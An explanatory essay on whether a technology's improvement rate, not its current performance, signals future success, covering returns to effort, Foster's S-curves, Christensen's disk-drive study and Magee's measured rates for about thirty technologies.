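# Improvement rate rather than current level as the signal of a rising technology

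## Level, rate and returns: what the claim says

Technologies improve at very different speeds, and people have tried to measure those speeds for about ninety years. In 1936 Theodore Wright used aircraft manufacturing records to propose that the cost of a product falls in a regular way as factories make more of it. The best-known later example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. Forecasters now have similar records for dozens of products, from solar panels to beer, and use them to estimate technology costs years ahead.

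These records also bear on the common choice between investing money or research time in an incumbent, the established technology that now does a job best or most cheaply, and investing it in a challenger, a newer technology that does the same job less well. People usually compare the two by what each can do today, which always favors the incumbent. But the challenger may do worse partly because people have invested so little in it so far. The claim is that the speed of a challenger's gains, measured against its own past or on particular parts of the job, is a better guide than its current performance to what further investment in it would achieve.

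### Three quantities

The level of a technology is how well it performs at a given moment. Researchers usually express it as output per unit of cost, mass, volume or time, such as watts per dollar for solar panels, so that a machine does not look better merely because it is larger. They call this ratio a functional performance metric.

The improvement rate is the proportional gain in that metric per year. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, write it as the constant k in

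q = q0·exp(k·t)

where q0 is performance at the start and t is the number of years since. A k of 0.10 means a gain of about 10.5% a year. On a logarithmic scale the performance of such a technology climbs in a straight line, and k is the slope. The rate belongs to a whole technological domain, meaning the set of artifacts that serve one function using one recognizable body of knowledge. Singh and colleagues therefore follow the record-setting performances in the domain, whoever achieves them, because one firm's product line can stall while the field moves on. They regard the rate as an important indicator of how much a technology may matter in future, which is the claim in its simplest form.

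Returns to effort, written β, are the percentage gain in performance from one percent more cumulative effort. Effort means whatever people put into improvement, such as researcher-years, money or computation. Economists call this kind of ratio an elasticity. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define it as the slope of output against input on logarithmic axes, and note that for a power function it is the exponent. If performance equals A·E^β, where E is cumulative effort and A is a constant, each doubling of effort multiplies performance by 2^β, so performance doubles when β is 1 and rises by 41% when β is 0.5.

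Unlike k, β does not depend on calendar time. For this reason, the management consultant Richard Foster argued in the 1980s for plotting a technology's progress against effort. β is closely related to the scaling exponents that AI researchers measure, which describe how steeply a model's error falls as computation grows.

### A tenfold deficit and a better exponent

The technology with the higher level of performance can have the lower returns to effort, as an invented example shows. Suppose the incumbent's performance is 10·E^0.3, where E is effort, and it has received 1,000,000 units of effort. A million raised to the power 0.3 is about 63.1, so the incumbent's performance is about 631. The challenger's performance is 2·E^0.5, and it has received 1,000 units. The square root of 1,000 is about 31.6, so the challenger's performance is about 63.

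The challenger's current level is a tenth of the incumbent's, but doubling cumulative effort would raise the challenger's level by 41% and the incumbent's by only 23%. Doubling would also take just 1,000 units of effort for the challenger, compared with a million for the incumbent.

| Cumulative effort on each | Incumbent, 10·E^0.3 | Challenger, 2·E^0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 79 | 63 |
| 3,125 | 112 | 112 |
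| 10,000 | 158 | 200 |
| 100,000 | 316 | 632 |
| 1,000,000 | 631 | 2,000 |

The curves cross where 2·E^0.5 = 10·E^0.3, which gives E^0.2 = 5 and E = 5^5 = 3,125. Beyond that point, the challenger performs better at equal effort. At about 100,000 units of effort, it would match the incumbent's current performance with a tenth of the incumbent's effort.

In the top row, however, the incumbent stood at 79 after only 1,000 units of effort, ahead of where the challenger is now. Someone comparing the two technologies at the same early stage would still have picked the incumbent, so correcting the level for effort is not enough. The exponent distinguishes them, and measuring it requires at least two points on the curve.

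A second subtlety is that almost any young technology offers large gains for little effort, so these gains cannot by themselves show that it will overtake. The gain from one more unit of effort is β·q/E, which is about 0.032 for the challenger and 0.00019 for the incumbent, a ratio of roughly 167. The challenger's better exponent contributes only a factor of 1.67. The remaining factor of 100 arises because the challenger has a tenth of the incumbent's performance on a thousandth of the effort. If the challenger had the incumbent's exponent of 0.3 and kept its present level of 63, its next thousand units of effort would still bring about 15 points, against 0.2 for the incumbent. But at equal effort it would always stay at about 80% of the incumbent's level.

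### Why a fast year proves little

The example supplies the exponents. In practice nobody can look them up, and what people mostly have is a yearly rate. The two are linked. If cumulative effort grows at a steady rate g, so that E = E0·exp(g·t), then putting this into A·E^β gives a performance that grows as exp(β·g·t). Hence

k = β·g

and the yearly rate is the returns multiplied by the growth of effort.

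Under this relation, one technology can improve faster per year than another simply because effort on it is growing faster. Suppose both technologies have a β of 0.3. Researchers are excited about the challenger, so its cumulative effort doubles every year, while effort on the incumbent grows by 10%. The challenger then gains 23% a year (2^0.3 is 1.23) and the incumbent 2.9% (1.1^0.3 is 1.029). Doubling the effort would improve both by the same percentage, even though the challenger looks far more promising on a chart against time. The challenger can't keep up this pace, because effort that doubles yearly multiplies about a thousandfold in a decade. Once its effort grows by only 10% a year, the challenger will also gain 2.9% a year.

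Forecasters call k = β·g Sahal's identity, after a 1979 observation about costs and production. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested it on 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), measuring progress by unit cost and using cumulative production as a stand-in for effort. They compared each technology's exponent with the ratio of the two growth rates, and the values clustered tightly along the line of equality. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues repeated the check on 51 products in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), and their data contain real instances of the trap.

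| Product | Fall in cost per year (k) | Growth of cumulative production per year (g) | Exponent (β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser diodes | 0.293 | 0.824 | 0.270 |
| Phenol | 0.078 | 0.089 | 0.853 |
| Transistors | 0.498 | 0.582 | 0.849 |

Laser diodes became about 25% cheaper each year, and phenol, an industrial chemical, about 7.5% cheaper. But each doubling of cumulative production cut the cost of phenol by about 45% and that of laser diodes by only 17%. Laser diodes still got cheaper faster because their cumulative production more than doubled every year.

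I would not lean too hard on the exact figures.

 

The phenol and laser diode records cover only 14 and 12 years. Lafond and colleagues had to estimate production from before their data begin, and that correction raises the exponent of products whose output grows slowly. For laser diodes, whose output varied greatly from year to year, β times g is 0.22, below the measured 0.293. These problems are still too small to eliminate the contrast. Transistors combined a very fast rate with an exponent as high as phenol's, so a fast rate is compatible with high returns, though it does not establish them.

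A steady rate of improvement can also mislead by hiding growth in the research needed to sustain it. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) took the number of transistors per chip to have grown at a constant 35% a year from 1971, and found that research effort had risen 18-fold. The paper defines research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, and on that definition it fell by 6.8% a year. Research productivity is different from β. If cumulative effort grew at about the same 6.8%, β was roughly 5 and need not have changed, even though holding the rate at 35% took more and more researchers. How far this pattern extends beyond such cases is disputed. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) followed patenting by US firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research input rose, although firms' growth declined after controlling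 for growth in patents.

Comparing the β of two technologies makes sense only when both are calculated with the same measures of performance and effort, because the exponent changes with both. In *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (2014), Magee, Basnet and colleagues tried patents, revenue and production as measures of effort across 28 domains. The exponent depended on the measure, but k did not. A β of 5 therefore can't be compared directly with the 0.849 that Lafond and colleagues report for transistors, since the two figures use different measures of performance and effort.

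Magee and colleagues also found that performance kept growing exponentially in domains where the number of patents did not, and that Sahal's identity gave poor estimates there. This is harder to reconcile with the whole idea of returns. Singh and colleagues conclude from this line of work that exponential improvement is fundamental over the long term and independent of effort variables such as the number of patents. If they are right, k is a property of the technology, and much of the trap disappears, because a challenger that improves quickly will keep doing so even when the enthusiasm fades.

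Ordinary data can hardly separate the effects of production and time, because both tend to rise smoothly together. Nagy and colleagues found that forecasts from cumulative production were only slightly better than forecasts from the date alone. War offers a cleaner test, since governments order weapons for reasons that have little to do with falling prices. In *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) studied American military production in the Second World War and found that production experience and outside technological progress contributed roughly equally to lowering costs. That suggests amending the relation to k = a + β·g, where a is progress from elsewhere, such as better materials or cheaper components. A challenger with a large a would keep improving without much effort of its own, though the incumbent might well benefit from the same advances.

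Even where researchers try to measure both growth rates, β can remain very uncertain. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates the returns to AI research by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency, 0.92 a year, by the growth of research inputs, 0.86 a year, which gives 1.07 with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cautions that computing power also grew rapidly over the period behind such estimates, so some of the gains they attribute to software may have come from computation. The uncertainty will usually be greater for an obscure challenger with a handful of data points than for AI, which is one of the most closely watched technologies in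 the world.

### Against its own past, and on parts of the job

The claim has two qualifiers, "on its own terms" and "on sub-tasks", and each answers a different weakness of the head-to-head score.

Judging a technology on its own terms means comparing it with its own past. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match its text-prediction error by a factor of 700, a k of about 0.94. Comparing a technology with the incumbent can make such progress nearly invisible. If a challenger climbs from 0.1% to 1% of the incumbent's performance, it has improved tenfold, but the gap has closed by less than one percentage point.

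A first prototype often performs badly for reasons unrelated to the principle behind it. Because it starts from such a low level, fixing those faults produces a large proportional gain that can't be repeated. A rate measured from the first working version therefore tends to overstate the new technology's progress. It is safer to measure from the first competently built version.

A sub-task is a part of the incumbent's job on which one can measure the challenger separately. Nagy and colleagues observe that no single number captures a technology's performance, since a computer has a speed, a storage capacity, a size and a cost, and one car may be faster while another is cheaper. An overall score has to average these somehow. If a job has ten equally weighted parts and the incumbent scores 90 on each, a challenger that scores 5 on nine parts and rises from 20 to 80 on the tenth moves its average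 only from 6.5 to 12.5. That still looks hopeless, although the challenger has almost caught up on one part. This matters most for a small research community, which may have worked on only that part.

Measuring sub-tasks separately also makes cherry-picking easy. Among ten sub-tasks, one will probably show a good trend by luck, so researchers should choose which one to track before looking at the results. If the job requires all ten to work, the challenger will become useful only when the slowest is good enough, however fast the best one improves.

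Showing that a challenger's rate of improvement foretold its success therefore requires a metric that kept its meaning over enough years, and records from the whole domain. It also requires evidence that the rate reflected returns on effort. Someone must have measured the effort, or at least shown that it was not simply growing faster on the challenger's side.

The formula in the worked example keeps β constant. Many accounts of technological change instead describe progress as an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then flat. On such a curve, extrapolating the rate from the steep middle would overestimate later progress, while extrapolating from the early years would underestimate it. Singh and colleagues doubt that the flattening holds up over the long term. They cite optical photolithography, the printing of circuit patterns with light, where an apparent plateau in alignment performance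 did not last. But a funder who has to choose this year may not be able to wait out even a temporary plateau.

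## Magnetic recording: gain per year against gain per unit of effort

Richard Foster's 1986 book *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* starts from the observation that technologies improve because engineers work on them, not simply because time passes. On a chart against time, a technology's progress seems to slow when companies cut their spending on it and speed up when they spend more. Foster wanted the horizontal axis to show cumulative effort instead, in researcher-years or money, so that the slope at any point shows how much improvement the next unit of effort brings.

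On such a chart, he argued, a technology typically traces an S-curve. Early spending buys little, because researchers are still learning which problems matter and many of their experiments fail. Progress then becomes fast, and later slows as the technology nears a physical limit, such as the greatest possible strength of a fiber. The simplest formula with this shape is the logistic,

dq/dE = r·q·(1 − q/L)

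where q is performance, E is cumulative effort, L is the limit and r is a constant. The gain in units of performance is greatest when q is half of L. The percentage gain, however, shrinks from the very beginning. By the midpoint it is half its initial value, and at 90% of the limit it is a tenth.

Foster advised managers of a leading technology to watch for approaches that perform worse but are improving at a more productive rate, and to shift their research to them before the curves cross. *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle* (Ayres, 1987) reports that Foster cites many cases in which a younger technology returned 5 to 20 times as much on research spending as an established competitor near its limits.

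One of Foster's cases is phthalic anhydride, an ingredient of plastics and paints, which Allied and Monsanto made from naphthalene. A rival process that started from orthoxylene was at first less efficient, but it improved more per researcher-year, mainly because its theoretical maximum yield was higher. Naphthalene has ten carbon atoms and the product has eight, so the reaction has to burn two off, while orthoxylene already has eight. A kilogram of naphthalene can give at most about 1.16 kilograms of product, and a kilogram of orthoxylene about 1.40. Foster thought the two companies should have switched their research sooner or bought a license, as Monsanto eventually did. A chemist could have calculated the higher maximum before anyone ran the new process well, which makes it a better basis for a bet than the rate of improvement alone.

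His figures for rayon tire cord, the fabric that reinforces a tire, are more detailed. The index in this table sets rayon's starting performance at 1.

| Research spending on rayon | Gain in performance | Index afterwards | Index points per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $60 million | 800% | 9.0 | 0.13 |
| Next $15 million | 25% | 11.25 | 0.15 |
| Last $25 million | 5% | 11.8 | 0.02 |

Much of the steady fall in the percentages comes from dividing by an ever larger base. In units of performance, the middle $15 million produced slightly more improvement per dollar than the first $60 million. Returns fell only in the last stretch, by about 85%. The elasticity β follows the same pattern, falling from about 1.0 in the middle stretch to 0.17 in the last. The first two rows alone would have given a manager little warning of this drop. By the end, nylon was already better than rayon, but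 it too was approaching its limits, apparently without DuPont's knowledge, while polyester was improving rapidly.

Foster had direct records of research effort on one technology, which most later researchers lack. Ayres explains that such records are rare because companies seldom publish what they spend, and because it is hard to assign the spending to a single measure of performance. But Foster chose his examples after the winners were known, so they can illustrate the rule without showing how often it would have misled someone.

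### Disk drives from 1970 to 1989

Clayton Christensen, who later developed the theory of disruptive innovation, tested Foster's framework on the disk drive industry in the first of two 1992 papers titled *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve*. A disk drive stores data as magnetized spots on a spinning disk, and engineers measure its progress by areal density, the amount of data per square inch of disk surface. Across the industry, density rose by about 34% a year from 1970 to 1989, or roughly 260-fold in all, which means it doubled every 28 months. Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, found the same doubling time using data that run to 2009.

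Steady growth of 34% a year gives a straight line on a logarithmic chart against time, whether the technology is young or old. Christensen then replaced the years with industry revenue, as a proxy for engineering effort, and found that the same amount of revenue came with larger gains in density later than it had earlier. If density follows a power of effort, these rising returns require a β above 1. Since k = β·g, density was then growing faster than effort in percentage terms. Magnetic recording was still on the lower part of Foster's curve, where the slope steepens, more than thirty years after the first disk drive went on sale.

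Foster's rule then implied that three rivals, bubble, optical and flash memory, would not soon displace it. Their later histories differ a good deal:

- Bubble memory moved tiny magnetized regions through a thin film, with no spinning parts. Texas Instruments and other American makers gave it up in 1981, and by the end of that decade it survived only in niches such as military equipment.
- Optical disks became a standard way to sell music, films and software, but they never became the main working storage of computers.
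- Flash memory, which holds electric charge in chips, replaced magnetic disks in most new laptops during the 2010s. Magnetic disks kept much of the bulk storage in data centers, where cost per byte matters most.

The implied forecast therefore held for about two decades, but this supports the rule only modestly. Bubble memory had already failed by 1992, and in most years an incumbent is likely to last a while longer. Foster's rule also compares two slopes, but a chart of magnetic recording shows only one.

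Sood and colleagues also measured the rival technologies, but only per year. Using data through 2009, they estimated k at 0.31 for magnetic storage, 0.26 for semiconductor memory (which includes flash) and 0.12 for optical disks. The ranking of the top two is uncertain because the semiconductor record began only in 2002 and its estimate has a standard error of 0.066. Still, areal density would not have shown flash catching up, although flash was about to become the main storage in laptops. Flash won there because it was faster, used less power and survived being dropped, and because a laptop needs only a modest amount of storage. A forecaster would have had to track those qualities separately to predict this.

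Revenue is also a rough proxy for effort. Better drives attract more buyers, so revenue is partly a result of gains in density as well as a cause of them. If companies spent a growing share of their revenue on research, effort grew faster than revenue and Christensen's method overstated the returns. Disk makers' revenue also leaves out research done elsewhere, and Sood and colleagues attribute part of the gain in areal density to advances in semiconductors, fiber optics and microelectronics. Some of what looks like a high return on the disk industry's own work probably came from research in those fields.

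### Plateaus that only some companies saw

Christensen's results for individual companies are more awkward for Foster. Each component of a drive, such as the head that reads and writes the data, supposedly has its own S-curve. But the same component reached its plateau at levels that differed by nearly an order of magnitude between companies. A physical limit cannot have stopped the companies at the low end, since others went almost ten times further with the same technology.

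Christensen argued that a forecast of maturity can cause a plateau. Managers who expect a component to reach its limits move their engineers to its successor. The old component then stops improving at that company, which makes the forecast look correct. He also found that companies that switched early to new components gained no strategic advantage over those that kept improving the old ones, which is hard to reconcile with Foster's advice.

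Plotting performance against effort should protect against this error. When engineers leave a technology, its curve should stop because no further effort accumulates, whereas a chart against time would show it going flat. But this works only if effort is recorded separately for each component. If an analyst measures effort by the company's total revenue, the curve keeps extending to the right after engineers abandon the component, producing the same false plateau. Foster's rayon figures avoid this problem.

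A plateau can also reflect the choice of metric more than the state of the technology. Ayres draws on a 1962 study by John Enos of cracking, the process by which refineries break heavy oil into gasoline. Three successive generations of the process, which cost $7 million, $11 million and $15 million to develop, improved the gasoline's performance by 22%, 35% and 25%. That performance did not improve after 1942, so cracking would have looked mature to anyone judging it by fuel quality. But by 1955 refiners had more than tripled the 1942 process's output per hour of labor and more than quadrupled its output per unit of energy.

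In his companion paper, *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S‐Curve. Part II* (1992), Christensen found that newcomers had what Foster called the attacker's advantage in architectural innovation, which changes how the parts of a drive fit together, but not in component innovation. So even an investor who read a component's slope correctly could not conclude from it that a new company was about to win.

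### The case for time

Christopher Magee's group at MIT takes the opposite view, that performance is better measured against time. In his 2014 doctoral thesis, *Cross-domain comparison of quantitative technology improvement using patent derived characteristics*, Benson followed 28 technological domains and found that all of them improved exponentially. He compared several measures of effort and concluded that the evidence favored time as the fundamental variable, contrary to theories that attribute progress to production. He also found no correlation between the number of patents in a domain and its improvement rate.

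Magee and colleagues report that a straight line through the logarithm of performance against time explained more than 70% of the variance in all 28 domains. A power law using patents as the measure of effort explained less than half the variance in 9 of those domains. Singh and colleagues cite Farmer and Lafond, who showed in 2016 that long-term trends behave as random walks around an exponential in time. Each year's unexpected change carries over into the next, so forecasts become less certain the further ahead they look.

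These are good reasons to forecast with time, but weaker evidence about what causes improvement. Under k = β·g, a technology driven entirely by effort also follows a clean exponential against time whenever its effort grows steadily, so finding one is not evidence against Foster. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) sets out the standard economic model of research, in which steadily growing effort also produces exponential improvement, even when improvement becomes harder as a technology advances.

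Patents are also a doubtful measure of effort. Magee and colleagues had production and revenue data only for integrated circuits, so they used patents to measure effort in the other 27 domains. How much a company patents depends partly on its legal strategy, so a poor fit may only mean that patent counts are a bad measure of research. Benson's failure to find a correlation is less damaging than it sounds, because a large field with flat effort should improve slowly however many patents it holds.

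Foster's defenders would find it harder to explain the domains in which performance kept growing exponentially but patenting did not. They would have to say that unpatented work or advances in other fields made up the difference. This is possible, and disk drives did benefit from advances in other fields, but the more progress comes from outside, the less a company can learn from its own effort curve.

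Magee and colleagues think time describes long-run change better when the data come from many different designs, and that experience curves, which relate cost to cumulative production, may suit a single design in a single factory. Foster's rayon data are closer to the single-design case, while the disk industry's areal density, which passed through several generations of heads and disks, is closer to the case of many designs. If so, both camps could be right about their own data. But a funder wants to know what happens when someone deliberately doubles a whole field's research budget, and a good fit against time cannot show that.

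### Long waits and sudden steps

The marketing researchers Sood and Tellis argue that progress is sporadic, with many periods of no improvement and then spurts of large improvements. This differs from the smooth curves drawn both by those who measure gain per year and by those who measure gain per unit of effort. Gas discharge lighting, for example, stagnated for years and fell behind arc discharge, a competing technology that improved every few years. After almost 20 years, a substantial improvement put gas discharge ahead again.

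Sood and colleagues turned this observation into a forecasting model, Step And Wait, and fitted it to 25 technologies in six markets. The model treats performance as flat until it jumps, and estimates the size of the next jump and the wait before it from the technology's own history and from the histories of the others. For computer storage it gives these averages:

| Storage technology | Wait between steps | Size of a step |
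|---|---|---|
| Magnetic | 1.25 years | 1.4-fold |
| Magneto-optical | 4.5 years | 2.4-fold |
| Semiconductor | 5.0 years | 2.5-fold |
| Optical | 10.8 years | 3.6-fold |

Someone who watched optical storage for three years would most likely have measured a rate of zero, or more than 50% a year if those years happened to include a step. Both figures are far from the long-run k of 0.12. Magnetic storage improved in small, frequent steps, so even a short record gave a fair idea of its rate. An observer therefore has to watch for at least the usual time between steps, which nobody knows yet for a young technology.

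The researchers tested the model by hiding the last five years of each record. In the versions that used only past performance, the median error on a logarithmic scale was 0.20 for Step And Wait, 0.27 for a logistic S-curve and 0.45 for an exponential. Assuming no change for five years gave an error of 0.24, lower than either smooth curve. Part of the irregularity arises because they counted only the best product on sale, and a technology can improve steadily in the laboratory for years between launches. A slow technology may also not improve at all in five years. The result gives good reason to distrust a smooth curve's forecast for the next few years, but it does not refute an exponential trend over several decades.

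They had no figures for research spending, so they could not determine whether effort or time matters more. One finding gives Foster's view some support. As the number of competing technologies in a market rose, each improved in smaller steps and after longer waits. The authors had predicted this pattern, reasoning that money, researchers and laboratories are limited in the short run, so more rivals leave less for each. If they are right, a challenger in a crowded field may improve slowly because it is short of researchers, and its yearly rate would then understate what more funding could achieve.

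## Measured improvement rates for about thirty technologies

A record of a technology's performance is enough to calculate its yearly improvement rate, even when nobody knows how much research went into it. Magee and his colleagues have calculated such rates for technologies as different as optical fiber and hybrid corn, following the same steps each time. Solar panels make a good example because their record has the most data points.

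### From prices to a rate

Magee's group starts by deciding what counts as one technology. "Storing energy" is too broad, because batteries, capacitors and flywheels rely on different science. *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement* (Basnet and Magee, 2017) therefore treats them as three domains. Solar photovoltaics, the panels that turn light directly into electricity, are another domain.

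Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, want the functional performance metric to include whatever affects the decision to buy. For solar panels they use watts per dollar, which assumes a certain kind of customer. Someone equipping a satellite might care more about watts per kilogram.

The performance data come from scientific articles, magazines and industry reports. Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*, list 35 data points for solar panels, from 1968 to 2009. They fit the trend using only the data points that beat every earlier one. If a series is long enough, they also leave out the years before 1976, to match the period their patent data cover.

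The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of these figures. For solar panels, the line's slope, k, is 0.095, which means watts per dollar double about every 7.3 years. The line accounts for 94% of the variation.

Two prices are enough to calculate the improvement rate k by hand. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, give the price of a watt of solar capacity as $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 money, and $0.82 in 2013. A dollar therefore bought 0.00052 watts in 1956 and 1.22 watts in 2013, about 2,330 times as much. The natural logarithm of 2,330 is 7.75, and dividing by 57 years gives a k of 0.136 per year.

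The rate measured from the first cells in 1956 is well above 0.095 and about a third higher than the rate since 1980, mainly because of the early years. The rate has been about 0.10 since 1980, so it must have been about 0.185 between 1956 and 1980.

The record-breaker rule makes progress look smoother than it was. Solar prices strayed far from their trend in the early 2000s, but a series of new records only cannot show a setback. Because such a series always rises, a good fit to a rising line is not very impressive, especially with few points. For fuel cells, the line accounts for 99% of the variation in only five data points. The rule would also leave almost nothing to fit for a technology that got worse, such as American nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 0.13 a year on the same logarithmic scale in Farmer and Lafond's data.

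### Fast and slow domains

The group's original set had 28 domains. Basnet and Magee count 71 metrics for 27 of them, with rates from 3% to 65% a year. These percentages are k times 100. At the top of the range they understate the yearly gain, since a k of 0.65 means performance rises about 92% in a year.

The set grew to 30 when Basnet added permanent magnets, and Barry, Triulzi and Magee added hybrid corn. Corn yields rose by only 1.2% a year, which extended the range downward. Triulzi and Magee give these rates, among others:

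| Domain | Metric | k |
|---|---|---|
| Optical telecommunication | Data rate × distance per dollar | 0.651 |
| Wireless telecommunication | Data rate | 0.504 |
| Magnetic resonance imaging | Resolution per unit of time and cost | 0.475 |
| Processor chips | Transistors per chip | 0.363 |
| LED lighting | Light per lamp | 0.362 |
| Capacitors | Energy stored per kilogram | 0.146 |
| Solar photovoltaics | Watts per dollar | 0.095 |
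| Batteries | Energy stored per kilogram | 0.070 |
| Combustion engines | Power per kilogram | 0.057 |
| Incandescent lighting | Light per dollar | 0.045 |
| Electric motors | Power per kilogram | 0.031 |
| Hybrid corn | Bushels per acre | 0.012 |

Technologies that handle information mostly rank near the top, and those that store or convert energy near the bottom. One exception is electrical telecommunication, which improved at a rate of 0.143 in data from 1858 to 1983, no faster than capacitors.

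Some of these metrics do not meet the group's own standard. The aircraft metric, for example, is passengers times miles per hour. It does not account for cost or mass, so a larger airplane scores higher even if it costs proportionally more. LEDs improved faster than incandescent bulbs and went on to replace them, but the gap between 0.362 and 0.045 does not measure how quickly LEDs were catching up, because one rate is for light per lamp and the other is for light per dollar.

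Batteries and capacitors share a metric, so they can be compared more directly as incumbent and challenger. The ratio of battery to capacitor performance shrinks at 0.076 a year, the difference between their improvement rates. If capacitors start with a tenth of the batteries' performance, they take ln(10)/0.076 ≈ 30 years to catch up.

Magee (2008), in *Progress towards a “more useful theory” of Engineering Innovation*, used improvement rates to predict when some technologies would overtake their rivals. He expected capacitors to beat batteries in numerous applications by about 2015 and in almost all applications in about 30 years, and solar panels to beat oil for generating electricity in numerous applications by about 2020. The solar prediction came true. The capacitor prediction looks poor so far, since batteries still power nearly all phones and electric cars, though the 30 years run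 until 2038. Both challengers were improving faster than their rivals, so a higher rate alone was not enough to tell which would overtake its rival by the predicted date.

### The same technology measured twice

A domain's improvement rate is meaningful only if reasonable metrics give roughly the same answer. Farmer and Lafond assembled unit costs for 66 technologies, mostly from other sources, and the few that overlap with Magee's domains can be used to check this.

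| Technology | Metric used by Magee's group | Their k | Farmer and Lafond's k, from unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar photovoltaics | Watts per dollar | 0.095 | 0.10 |
| Memory chips | Transistors per chip | 0.432 | 0.45 |
| Wind turbines | Watts per dollar | 0.092 | 0.04 (Denmark) |
| Magnetic disks | Data per cubic centimeter | 0.319 | 0.58 |
| DNA sequencing | Base pairs per dollar | 0.293 | 0.84 |

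The two sources give almost the same rate for solar panels and for memory chips. Their rates differ by about a factor of two for wind turbines and for disks, and by almost three for DNA sequencing. In both sources, the three information technologies improve much faster than the two energy technologies, but the order of the three is reversed. These rates can distinguish a fast technology from a slow one, but a challenger's lead of a few tenths over a fast incumbent may only reflect the choice of metric or period.

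For DNA sequencing, the period matters more than the metric, since both sources measure cost. Magee's data run from 1970 to 2004, while Farmer and Lafond's cover 2001 to 2013, when laboratories switched to a new generation of sequencing machines. Over those twelve years the cost of reading a genome fell more than 20,000-fold, whereas at Magee's rate it would have fallen about 34-fold. Anyone who used the long record in 2004 to forecast the next decade would have correctly expected rapid improvement but greatly underestimated the rate.

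### Why chips improve faster than engines

*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) begins its explanation with a pool of ideas that all technologies share. Inventors make new ideas by combining old ones, often from distant fields. The Wright brothers, for example, saw that a pilot must actively control an airplane as a rider controls a bicycle, and birds gave them the idea of using the wing tips to control roll.

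In the simulation, each idea gets on average one chance per time step to combine with another, and each attempt succeeds with probability P. A pool of N ideas makes N/2 pairs and so gains P·N/2 new ideas. It therefore grows exponentially at the rate

K = ln(1 + P/2)

which is 0.118 when P is 0.25. Progress is exponential because every new idea gives inventors more to combine.

But the pool can run out. If a combination may use each basic idea only once, five basic ideas allow only 31 combinations, while twenty allow more than a million. New basic ideas come from science, which depends on instruments that engineers build. When Basnet and Magee started the simulation with five basic ideas and let science add new ones slowly, the pool repeatedly stopped growing, and its average rate fell to between 0.04 and 0.055. This stop-and-start growth resembles the long waits and sudden steps that Sood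 and Tellis found in real technologies.

Each domain then turns this common growth into a rate of its own:

k = K·A/d

The number d counts the components affected by a change to one component, including that component. Engineers keep a change only if it improves the whole product, which happens less often when the change affects many other parts. The number A measures how strongly performance depends on size. Halving a transistor's dimensions allows roughly eight times as many computations per second in the same volume, so A is 3. A blast furnace's capacity grows with its volume and its cost with its surface, so A is 1. With K at 0.118, a chip whose components did not affect one another would improve at 0.354, and a furnace with a d of 3 would improve at 0.039.

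One reason to expect a low d for chips is that they process signals at very low power, which lets designers isolate the parts from one another. Engines and motors carry a lot of power, so designers must match the parts closely and spend much of their time on side effects such as heat.

If this were right, a funder could guess from a challenger's design how fast it would improve, even before it had any track record.

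To test the idea, Basnet and Magee needed to count interactions in 27 very different domains. They read 60 patents to find words that inventors tend to use when one part causes trouble for another. They chose six, including "prevent", "undesirable" and "overcome", and counted them in about 100 of the most-cited patents in each domain. Domains with fewer of these words did tend to improve faster. The correlation between k and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, with a p-value of 0.002.

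A correlation of 0.56 accounts for about 31% of the variation, which is respectable for a crude measure. The model could explain more, since the test ignored A. Some domains fit badly. Superconductors, for example, had one of the lowest word counts but improved at only 0.095. Genome sequencing had to be left out because chemical formulas in the patents distorted the count. The correlation was positive in every random half of the 27 domains tested, though this cannot rule out a bias that all 27 share, such as a difference in how engineers in older fields write patents.

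A rival explanation is that fast domains are simply those where research spending grew fastest. Magee's 2008 figures for three industries count against it:

| Industry | Research spending, 1965 | Research spending, 2004 | Yearly improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | $150 million | $51 billion | Under 1% |
| Turbines | $150 million | $9 billion | 4% |
| Chips | $125 million | $28 billion | 35% |

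Spending grew at nearly the same rate in drugs and in chips, about 0.15 and 0.14 a year. If k = β·g holds, the returns to effort in chips were more than 30 times those in drugs. Three industries is a small sample, and it is far from clear how to measure the performance of drugs. Still, this is the kind of evidence needed to support the claim about rates, because growth in effort cannot explain the difference in rate here.

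Magee argues against another suspicion, that an industry keeps to a steady rate because it has adopted that rate as a target. Chip makers did plan around Moore's law, but he says that more than 40 long records show exponential progress and that nobody had announced a target for the technologies other than chips. He also doubts that a bold prediction in 1965 would have made batteries improve at 35% a year, which seems fair.

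### Whether a rate lasts another decade

Farmer and Lafond tested whether a technology's past rate is a good guide to its future. They describe the logarithm of its cost, y, as a random walk with a trend:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the average yearly change, which is negative when costs fall, and n(t) is that year's deviation from the average. Because these deviations have a lasting effect on cost, the best forecast starts from today's cost, not from the value on a fitted line, and extends the average slope of the last m years.

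The expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead is proportional to

τ + τ²/m

The τ term comes from surprises that accumulate after the forecast. The other term comes from error in the estimated slope, and the effect of that error grows with each year of extrapolation. With five years of data, the squared error is 25 times as large at ten years as at one year, so the typical error is five times as large.

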